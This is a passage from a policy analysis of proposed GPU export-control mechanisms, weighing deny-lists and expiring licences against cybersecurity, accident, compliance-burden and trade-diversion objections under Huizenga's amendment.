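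If NVIDIA checked a chip's identity before each driver download and found the chip on an official list of revoked accelerators, it could no longer plausibly deny knowing that the chip was revoked. Supplying the driver would then be much riskier, so NVIDIA has a legal reason not to check unless a law requires it to.

### Whether a refusal check would harm lawful owners

Reber's security objection is strongest against a deny-list. Attackers who stole the signing key could add every GPU in a lawful data centre to the list, and those GPUs would not start once the new list reached them. With expiring licences, a stolen key would do less damage to lawful owners, because attackers could issue licences but not cancel them. To stop a lawful data centre, they would have to block renewals until its spare licences ran out.

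A defender of refusal could also point out that NVIDIA's signing keys are already an attractive target. Someone who stole the firmware key could sign firmware that disables GPUs, though they would still need to get owners to install it. A refusal check would add another way to disable many GPUs at once, and more people and organisations that could make a mistake or lose a key.

Huizenga's amendment addresses this objection by requiring the Secretary to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks when developing stronger mechanisms. It does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that "meaningfully" undermines a chip's cybersecurity. An expiring licence might meet that standard if an independent team had tested it thoroughly, but nobody has published such a test.

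Accidents may be a bigger danger than attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A mistake in a refusal check could stop lawful data centres in the same way.

A full deny-list would almost never match a lawful chip by coincidence, but officials could put the wrong chip on it. For example, if smugglers had copied a lawful server's serial number, revoking that number might stop the lawful server. An identity based on the chip's fused key would avoid this problem if the exporter recorded it before the sale.

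Licences create a more regular risk. If a foreign data centre had 100,000 GPUs, each needing 20 renewals a year, and one renewal in 10,000 failed, 200 GPUs would stop each year, or about four a week. Many large training runs need all their GPUs to work in step, so one stopped GPU could interrupt work on thousands of others until staff replaced it.

The issuer could reduce this risk by sending renewals early and giving each chip a grace period. NVIDIA already does something similar for vGPU customers. But every extra day of grace also lets a diverted chip run for another day, so an authority that wanted to stop chips within a week could offer lawful owners very little protection from its own failures.

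Lawful customers are already complaining about the burden of export controls. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He was willing to commit to using Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. His answer suggests some buyers would accept monitoring for easier access to chips, though a licence that could stop their servers would be a much bigger concession.

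### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The Townhall article supports the trade objection with an example from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under ITAR, the same export rules as missiles. The author, a former congressman who voted for the change, writes that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". He fears that buyers of AI chips will also avoid American products. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

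The Huawei figures are weak evidence about whether a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil would give up CUDA to avoid a licence check. They cover China, where American controls already keep out NVIDIA's best chips and the government wants companies to buy domestic ones. The satellite example is more relevant, because lawful foreign buyers had an alternative and some chose it.

China's treatment of the H20 is more direct evidence for the objection. The regulator summoned NVIDIA when tracking and remote shutdown had only been proposed, and Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip. They also had other reasons to favour Chinese suppliers, so it is hard to tell how much the security concerns mattered. But an actual refusal check would give a government stronger grounds for discouraging purchases than a proposal would.

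Supporters of chip security reply that these mechanisms could also benefit buyers by allowing more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries, an argument included in an earlier draft of the Act published by the House Rules Committee. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Secretary would have to recommend any such changes to Congress. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and met further conditions.

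This bargain is easier to offer for tracking than for refusal. Tracking gives the United States information about a foreign data centre, while expiring licences let it shut the data centre down. Buyers with no comparable alternative might accept such licences, especially if several countries shared control of them. Buyers that could get adequate chips from Huawei or another supplier would have a strong reason to do so.
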